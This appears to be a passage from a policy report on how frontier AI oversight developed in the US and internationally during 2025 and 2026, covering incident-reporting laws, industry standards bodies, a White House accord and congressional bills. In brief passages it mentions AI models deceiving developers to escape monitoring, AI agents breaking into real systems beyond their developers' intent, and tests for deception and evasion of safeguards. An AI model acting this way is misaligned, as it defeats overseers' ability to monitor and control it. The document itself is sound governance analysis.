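The main US legal protection for sharing is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" (such as signs of an attack or details of a flaw) and defensive measures with one another and with the government. Companies that follow its rules are protected from lawsuits over the sharing and from antitrust claims. The Act also keeps the information confidential and limits regulators' ability to use it against the company. British banks had asked for similar protection.

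The Act covers only cybersecurity. It applies to a warning that hackers are trying to steal a model, but probably not to a warning that a model can help someone make a pathogen, unless that warning also describes a cyber threat. The Frontier Model Forum therefore had to create its own legal arrangements for sharing information about biological and chemical risks.

Congress let the Act lapse at the end of September 2025, when its ten-year term ended. It revived the law in November until 30 January 2026, and later extended it to 30 September. A further law, approved on 2 September, extended it to 11 December 2026.

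Gold Eagle depends on the Act. A senior official told reporters at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the Act were not renewed, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Mondaq suggests that contracts or government policies might fill some of the gap. A contract can require participants to keep information confidential, but it cannot stop outsiders from suing them or exempt them from antitrust law.

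On 12 November the Super Intelligence Force, Trump's AI task force, discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, as well as national standards for how developers report safety incidents. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, describes these as options, and the meeting did not change the law. Mondaq reports widespread support for a long renewal of the existing protections, but every extension since they lapsed has lasted less than a year. They will end on 11 December unless Congress acts again.

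### Two joint bodies that closed in 2025

The Cyber Safety Review Board's position was even less secure than that of the 2015 Act. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022, on President Biden's order, to investigate major hacks much as accident investigators study plane crashes. Its members came from government and private companies. It could not compel anyone to hand over documents, but in April 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion in which Chinese hackers read senior US officials' email, and it called the company's security culture inadequate.

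The Biden administration asked Congress to establish the board in law and give it the power to demand evidence, but Congress did not. On 20 January 2025, the first day of Trump's second term, the department ended the membership of all its advisory committees, including the board. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against US telephone companies, at the time, and it never published its findings. The decision covered every committee, so it is not evidence that officials were punishing the board for its criticism. But a memo was enough to end the inquiry, and no law required the department to restart it.

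In March 2025 the department also closed the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), according to FDD's *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026). Since 2006 CIPAC had given companies and officials a protected setting for discussing threats. The department later created a successor, ANCHOR-CI, without the liability protection that companies had valued most, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Officials had wanted the replacement to include operators that had no clear place in CIPAC. More firms may therefore be able to join, but they have less reason to speak candidly.

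### Reporting required by state law

State laws apply to AI developers based on their size, whether or not they have joined a public-private body. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), the California and New York laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The European Union's threshold is 10^25.

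New York's duties also depend on revenue, applying to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California uses the same figure for its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, but also requires incident reports from smaller developers whose models pass the computing threshold.

New York and California set different deadlines for reporting AI incidents. Suppose a large developer discovers on 1 March 2027 that someone has stolen one of its models and used it to injure people, and the case meets both states' definitions of a reportable incident. The developer must report it to New York within 72 hours, by 4 March, and to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, by 16 March. If people are still in imminent danger, California also requires the developer to alert the police or another suitable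 authority within 24 hours. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports, because a company may not yet know what caused an incident. This is a better reason to let companies correct a first report later than to delay it, since officials may need to warn others before anyone has found the cause.

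California's definition is also narrow. It covers model theft or loss of control that leads to death or injury, as well as harm from a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. The Hugging Face breach, which did more than any other incident to increase support for wider sharing in 2026, caused no reported injuries and began during a test, so OpenAI may not have had to report it under SB 53.

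These laws require firms to report incidents but give them little to learn from in return. California keeps individual reports out of its public records and plans to publish anonymised summaries each year, so a rival developer might wait months to read a general account of a problem its own model shares. The state can pass a report to other government agencies but has no duty to warn other developers.

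Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any US state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Unlike a reporting deadline alone, an audit could uncover an incident that a company had failed to report. All three laws could lose their force if Congress overrides state AI rules, as the draft Great American AI Act would. The national reporting standards that Trump's task force discussed in November could then replace them, and those standards might be stricter or weaker.

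## From a proposed FINRA for AI to an industry body and a White House accord, June to December 2026

None of the three state laws on AI incidents requires developers to submit unreleased models for testing. In the summer of 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic each proposed a national body that could require it. The White House drafted an order to create one, but the draft stalled. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to set up a body without the government. So far the companies have signed only a looser accord with President Trump, under which each hires its own auditor. Several bills in Congress would add legal force, but none is close to passing.

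### A body that would grow by design

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his plan on 14 July after months of quiet briefings for the Trump administration, European officials and rival developers, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, urged the United States to create a standards body for frontier AI, with federal oversight and funding mostly from the industry. He named FINRA, the private regulator of US stockbrokers, as a model. FINRA's predecessor gained members and powers over decades, as scandals and new laws forced changes. Hassabis planned the growth of his body in advance:

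1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests with scores, and sets thresholds on them. Any organisation whose model reaches the thresholds becomes a "Frontier Lab".
2. Frontier labs voluntarily share new models with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. Once the testing method has proved "effective and robust", a frontier model has to pass before its developer can deploy it in the US market.
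4. The body at first develops its tests in consultation with the labs. Later it writes its own and keeps them from the labs.
5. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown in development among the frontier labs.

Because membership depends on a score, the body would not have to invite anyone, and a new company would come under its rules as soon as its models scored high enough. A score also measures what a model can do more directly than the computing thresholds in state laws do. But the body would have to decide how far to raise the threshold, if at all, as models improve. Suppose the threshold is 80% on a hacking benchmark and a small developer's model scores 85%. A year later the leading labs' models score 98%. If the body raises the threshold to 95%, the small developer no longer has to submit its models, although they are as useful to a criminal as before.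 If the threshold stays at 80%, the body will soon cover many of the startups and university groups that Hassabis wants to exempt. He asks for regular updates to keep pace with new capabilities but does not discuss this trade-off.

The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and other high-risk subjects. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with those that involve national security. For AI agents, the body might look for signs of deception or attempts to get past safeguards. Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every three months at first and dropping those that most models have mastered.

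Keeping tests secret from the labs matters because a lab that helped write a test could train its model to refuse those particular requests while still answering similar ones, and the model would pass. Writing good secret tests takes experts as skilled as the labs' own and a lot of computing power, so Hassabis expects the funding to be substantial. He told Axios that most of the board should be independent, including winners of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science. Industry, the government and developers of open models would also have seats.

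### When voluntary testing would become compulsory

Hassabis does not specify who would decide that the method had proved effective, by what measure or by what date. The labs would fund the body and could always argue that the tests needed another year of work. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary participation but asked for "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory testing. Bengio also wanted independent audits of whether companies had met the body's standards.

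The order Hassabis chose is defensible because current tests cannot yet certify a model as safe. A trial period would expose some of the tests' errors before they had legal consequences. But the body would learn least about developers that decline to take part.

The change also needs a legal basis. A private association cannot keep a product off the US market, so Congress or an agency with suitable powers would have to act. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped the body would be running "before year-end", but that target could only have applied to the voluntary stage. He also leaves open who would decide on the slowdown, which the body would coordinate "if deemed necessary".

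### Amodei's federal agency

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a model's release from the agency's first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested an American-led international forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies.

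All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before the public could use them, and they published their views within about five weeks of one another. During that time Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating the release of Mythos and Fable from export controls. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". A developer in Anthropic's position has a commercial reason to want a regulator with published rules, even a strict one.

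Amodei's agency would not depend on the labs for consent or money, so a careless developer could not opt out. But Congress would have to create it, and the Trump administration had publicly rejected anything resembling "an FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. Hassabis's body could start sooner and with less political resistance, but that is an advantage only if the voluntary stage leads to a compulsory one. Otherwise the country would have another testing body with no power over the labs, like the existing US testing centre.

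### Support and doubts

Hassabis's plan drew praise from people who seldom agree. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". Even David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and a consistent opponent of licensing, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. In their comments, neither Altman nor Musk promised to join, and Musk called the plan only a good starting point for discussions.

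Critics pointed to FINRA's record. Kahn cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which studied FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerage firms "restricted". FINRA restricted no firms in the first year, while SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms in securities cases, so it has an interest in finding misconduct, but it based its count on public records of complaints and regulatory actions. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. The leading AI labs have far more money than most brokerages, so fines would have to be much larger to affect them.

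### The draft order

Within a week of the essay, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a self-regulatory body of this kind. According to Kahn's summary, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. The SEC, which supervises FINRA, would have supervised the new body too.

Kahn explains the choice by calling the SEC the only federal agency with explicit legal power to delegate to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them, but Congress gave the federal energy regulator similar power over NERC. The law behind FINRA covers associations of stockbrokers, not of AI developers. An executive order could probably have set up a voluntary body under SEC oversight, but only a new act of Congress could have required developers to join.

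The White House never issued the order. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese financial news site's summary of reporting by The Information, attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both accounts can be true, because the two executives had access to the president and officials may have shared their doubts.

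The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything more. It was already working with developers on a separate, voluntary review of models' hacking skills. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended a meeting on that review on 4 August. According to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), smaller labs were unhappy that the details stayed private.

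### Three companies plan their own body

Public concern about AI rose sharply in September. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade, and on 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. He promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, which goes much further than giving them a few days with a model before launch. Hassabis supported the essay and linked it to his own plan. Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei, while Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax".

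On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body's provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

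李 lists four planned tasks:

- supporting tests by third parties before a developer releases a model
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out what the labs must do to meet the voluntary safety commitments they have already made
- certifying independent auditors and auditing organisations.

This mandate is in some ways wider than the one in Hassabis's July proposal, which concentrated on testing. The third task could be useful, because a promise to test a model "thoroughly" means little until someone defines how much testing that involves. But SAFA would have no supervisor like the SEC, and nobody has set out what it could do to a company that broke its rules, so for now it resembles the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme more than FINRA.

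The companies already had a joint safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. 李 describes SAFA as having more capacity to enforce standards and says it might take a direct part in testing. Politics may also have played a part in the decision to create a new body. Meta is a member of the Forum with a seat on its board, and ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products.

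Someone who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating an institution, whether or not it solves the problem. SAFA has not yet done anything that would answer this criticism.

### Whether SAFA should test models itself

The working group had not agreed whether SAFA should run its own tests. The US testing centre already examines frontier models before release, but some members thought it had too little money and staff for its growing workload. They proposed that SAFA run tests in addition to the centre's. Nobody had settled how SAFA and the centre would divide the work.

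If SAFA only writes standards and certifies auditors, it can stay small and avoid seeing its members' most valuable secrets. Its standards might be more realistic if its own staff ran the tests, but testing would cost far more, and the money would come from the companies whose models SAFA was testing. Testing by SAFA might also weaken the government centre, because a developer with limited time before a launch could offer its model to an industry body it helps to fund and give officials less time with it.

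In June, OpenAI also backed Appia, an effort to turn international standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can use. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes this as a missing layer of trust. SAFA's certified auditors would need such criteria, so the two projects could support each other or duplicate work.

### Who would take part

SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, would probably fall outside the first round but would come under SAFA's standards if their models became capable enough. The organisers had not decided how companies would become members or what say non-members subject to the standards would have.

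The working group discussed possible leaders including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the US testing centre and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. ETV Bharat wrote that the companies had approached Krishnan to be chief executive, while 李 cautioned that they had not formally contacted some of the people on the list.

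SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December 2026. One news aggregator reported an October opening, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not seem to have announced one. The companies' target of the end of the year or early 2027 has not yet passed.

### The "cartel" charge

On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but questioned which companies would draft them, which would have a say and which would benefit. He published this the day after Amodei called for a slowdown and two days before OpenAI confirmed the joint work, so he was probably objecting to the leading labs' wider campaign rather than the details of SAFA.

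A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit output or fix prices. An agreement among labs to slow down would limit output, and each company could postpone a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars without worrying that a rival would overtake it. Even if the companies agreed to this entirely for safety reasons, it could still harm their customers. A supervisor can help to separate safety measures from restraints that harm customers, as the SEC did when it cancelled the penalties on dealers who had undercut an agreed bond price, but no agency would have that power over SAFA.

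A bill introduced in the Senate on 23 July with one Republican co-sponsor would establish how antitrust law applies to sharing information about the risks of frontier models, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). The bill might protect the warnings that labs already exchange. Its stated purpose does not mention agreements to delay models, which go well beyond sharing information.

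Gomez also worries about who can afford to comply. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complicated certification process, while startups and developers of open models would find it much harder. Some people in the industry told The Information that SAFA could become a barrier to entry and leave open-model developers without a say in writing the standards.

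Open models are difficult for any such body because nobody can recall the copies once a developer has published a model for download. A company that sells access to a model on its own computers can still fix or withdraw it. Testing before release therefore matters more for open models, and failing the test hurts their developers more. Hassabis would apply his rules to all frontier models, open or closed, from any country. He warned that within 18 months models beyond any government's control could have dangerous biological and nuclear capabilities. But a US rule would mainly affect what companies offer in the United States. It could not stop people elsewhere from downloading a Chinese model, and Kahn notes that it would not reach models that a government builds for its own military.

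None of the three labs seems to have replied to Gomez directly, but some of their earlier proposals address his complaint. Hassabis exempted models below the frontier and wanted representatives of open-source developers on the board. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked the US government to establish formal standards and a regulator, which would take the final decisions away from the labs. The companies also sought federal oversight before they planned a body without it, which a cartel would not usually do. But companies can benefit from a regulator they asked for. The stockbrokers of the 1930s sought legal backing partly to stop competitors from cutting prices. The strongest reply would be to give smaller developers real votes on SAFA's benchmarks, but the companies had not decided whether to do that.

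### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, Musk's AI company, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* sets out its four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
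- A team inside the company checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the safeguards.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the process and receives the reports.

The signers also agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards. The text allows for legislation over time, since "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about 10 people would oversee it. The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* noted that nobody knew who would sit on the committee or whether its decisions would have any force.

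The accord suits a company that dislikes common rules, because each signer sets up its own controls, hires its own auditor and reports to its own board. This may explain why Zuckerberg and Huang, who had opposed the draft order, signed the accord. The accord also fits Trump's promise on the same day that his government would not limit AI development.

The companies that signed differ from those in the other joint bodies.

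| Company | Testing agreement with the US centre, May 2026 | Frontier Model Forum | Planning SAFA | Signed the accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | No | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | No | Yes |

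Only the three companies planning SAFA appear in every column. Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Nvidia joined although most of its business is in chips. The accord therefore brought in a company that had stayed out of the other arrangements, but only with terms that each company could largely interpret for itself.

KIOS's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised to. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center criticised the vague wording and argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation, including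 better safety methods. Amodei, one of the signers, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord had no dates when the companies signed it. Members of the Super Intelligence Force, Trump's AI task force, met the six companies on 3 December to set some, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

| Date | What the companies are to do |
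|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls, including controls that keep models out of systems they should not enter |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

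These commitments are firmer than anything in the September text, and outsiders can check some of them, such as whether a company has an external auditor on 1 January. But the statement included no penalty for missing a date, and the companies promised only to try to meet the date for the board meeting.

The companies are also to hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the controls the auditors will examine. An auditor could spend January helping to define the standards and then judge the company against them, which would make its verdict less independent. SAFA's plan to certify auditors would help, but SAFA would have to open within weeks to affect the first appointments. Until then, each company decides what counts as a qualified and independent auditor.

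The auditors report to company boards. Investors and directors may act on a bad report, since a serious incident could be very costly. Under the reported terms, companies do not have to publish audits or send them to the government. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the country should put "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents.

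### The FRONTIER Act

The main proposal that would have legal force is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party. It went to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The bill began as the safety part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that would have needed the approval of as many as eight committees. The sponsors split the draft so that each committee could handle its own subject (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

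The Act covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its requirements increase with a developer's size. They include publishing information about each model, planning how to manage severe risks, reporting incidents and undergoing independent audits. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that a new under secretary of commerce would license the organisations that carry out the assessments.

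The Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), the developer could ask for a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. It could then go to the federal district court in Washington and from there to the appeals court. Congress would receive a copy of every order. Breaking an order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a deliberate violation would be a crime.

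Under the Act, a government official would decide whether to stop a model, and private auditors would only supply evidence. This avoids the constitutional problem that brokers have raised against FINRA, a private body that imposes penalties itself. The Act would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. It would replace improvised decisions, such as the order that froze Anthropic's models, at least where officials cited that risk.

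The Act would block new state obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier models. Many Democrats dislike this, and on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revision that would preserve stronger state laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. The revision would also let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, even well before a risk became imminent. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that it would require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She had not released the full text.

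In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. A vote this year now looks very unlikely, and bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

### Anthropic's draft and the other bills

Anthropic has written its own bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early draft based on a framework the company published in June. That framework covers only companies that train very large models and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Under the draft, covered companies would have to test for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each developer regularly and report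 an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours.

The power to stop a model is much narrower than the one Amodei described in the summer. The government could act only against a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

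Suppose evaluators expected criminals to use a new model to shut down a hospital network, causing $400 million in losses and injuring 20 patients. Under the draft, the government could not block the model, because both figures fall below the thresholds. Baker Botts observes that no disclosed incident at a leading lab has yet caused damage on the required scale. High thresholds protect companies from arbitrary orders, and Anthropic recently faced a sudden one. But evaluators would have to predict the size of a disaster, and the company could contest every estimate in court.

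Other bills in Congress go further or take a different approach. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to maintain a way to shut down their advanced systems. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI bill in September, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. A 2025 bill would have the Energy Department test advanced models and recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress within 360 days, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This plan resembles Hassabis's trial period, but sets a deadline for the government to propose what comes next.

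| Proposal | Who would check models | How the government could stop one | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Private organisations with a federal licence | Order from the commerce secretary | In committee, with Trahan revising it |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Court order at the department's request | Private draft |
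| Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Permanent ban on systems that meet its definition | Introduced in September |
| Cantwell's framework | Government and independent experts | Audits before release | Outline, not a bill |
| Jayapal's federal charters | Isolated government test facilities | Emergency shutdown by federal inspectors | Outline, not a bill |

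Senator Maria Cantwell's outline could matter most of the last three. She is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reported before the November elections that she might chair the committee if Democrats won the Senate, which they did. From January they will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats. They will be able to choose which bills receive hearings, but they will need Republican votes to reach the 60 that most Senate bills require, or to override a veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber.

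The companies may prefer to settle with the present Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) quotes the reporter Rebecca Kern as saying that Democrats could push for stronger safeguards next year instead of accepting concessions in the current negotiations. Kern also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic helped shape the New York and Illinois laws. The two companies would therefore be less likely to resist a federal bill based on those laws, though other developers might still oppose it.

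## Networks of governments and calls for a wider membership, 2024 to 2026

A US law on frontier models would cover most of the companies that build them, but other governments would have no say in it, even though a failure at an American lab can harm people in their countries. Ten public institutes have worked together on testing methods since 2024, in a network that has kept the same members and narrowed its mandate. In the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had broken into real systems, larger and looser groups of governments began signing declarations. Australia, where one of the break-ins happened, proposed its own regulator.

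### Ten institutes and a new name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members are institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) describes them as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety.

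The members also ran tests together. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes an exercise that Britain, Singapore and Japan led, with other members contributing. They tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks, mainly to find better shared ways of testing agents.

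In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government, which took over as coordinator, said the "re-focus" reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The British and American members had already dropped "safety" from their names that year. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a move away from "institutional safety frameworks" towards rigorous, comparable evaluation methods.

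The new mandate is narrower in that the network now concentrates on measuring what models can do, but it is also broader because the results can serve purposes other than safety. A government can use the same methods to look for dangerous abilities or to choose a chatbot for its tax office.

The US testing centre hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST (2026) wrote that the emerging consensus reflected much of the centre's work and that the centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. The Trump administration may have found it easier to stay in a group devoted to measurement than in one devoted to safety.

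Companies and civil society groups attend the network's meetings but are not members. Industry and technical organisations took part in San Diego, and industry leaders and civil society organisations joined the members in Seoul in July 2026. China is the most important government that is not a member. Kenya is the only African member, and there are no members from Latin America.

### The first guidance document

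The network, now known by the initials NAAIMES, completed its first guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), around the time of the Seoul meeting. It advises third-party evaluators, which test models for governments and businesses, on automated evaluation. In this method, software, often another language model, marks a model's answers.

Under the guidance, evaluators should mark every model by the same criteria but need not always give every model the same prompt. Suppose an evaluator is testing whether two models can solve hard chemistry problems. The first does best with a short question, and the second does best when the prompt tells it to write out its reasoning. Giving both models the short question would understate what the second can do, so the evaluator should use the best prompt for each. But if a hospital plans to use one fixed prompt with whichever model it buys, the evaluator should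 test both models with that prompt.

The guidance also recommends checking a sample of the automatic marks against human judgement. It warns against "saturated" tests, on which the leading models all score so well that the results no longer distinguish between them.

The members started with a relatively easy part of testing. Their guidance does not explain how to build new tests or interpret results. It also leaves out red-teaming, tests of AI agents and tests of propensity, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Testers who followed only this guidance would probably not have foreseen the break-ins of 2026, because those involved agents that went beyond what their developers intended.

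AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that agents will get particular attention in the next round. Some members have published their own views on questions the network has not settled. The Canadian institute, for example, argues that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold details that could help an attacker, such as datasets on biological weapons or successful jailbreaks.

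### The September statement

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a much wider appeal on 21 September 2026, during the United Nations General Assembly. The text, in the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three demands:

- Companies should develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and give evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
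- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted testing.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when a model's capabilities cross a threshold.

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and the European Commission as signatories. The Finnish list has 22 leaders but 20 countries besides the Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The signatories included Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India. By late October more than 30 leaders had endorsed the appeal, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on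 AI Safety* (2026), a summary of an article by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr.

The word "mandatory" is stronger than anything the companies had accepted in Washington, but the leaders used it in a demand to companies and did not promise to pass laws requiring the tests. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement is not binding, specifies no thresholds and does not create the institution it describes.

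### The Paris Call

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought companies and governments together on 9 November. About 50 people took part, many by video, and the meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists three groups of signatories:

- six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
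- ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia
- four civil society groups, including Yoshua Bengio's research organisation LawZero.

Cohere therefore signed alongside OpenAI and Anthropic two months after its chief executive had accused the dominant American labs of forming a cartel.

The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives a different list, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omitting Sakana AI. Its nine countries match those whose leaders attended, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), so the Dutch government may have listed attendees as signatories. The declaration also remains open to new endorsements, so its list of supporters may change.

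The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, drawing on the international network's work, and to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format in a shared public repository. Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels, and all the signatories will strengthen early warning of serious incidents and explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help.

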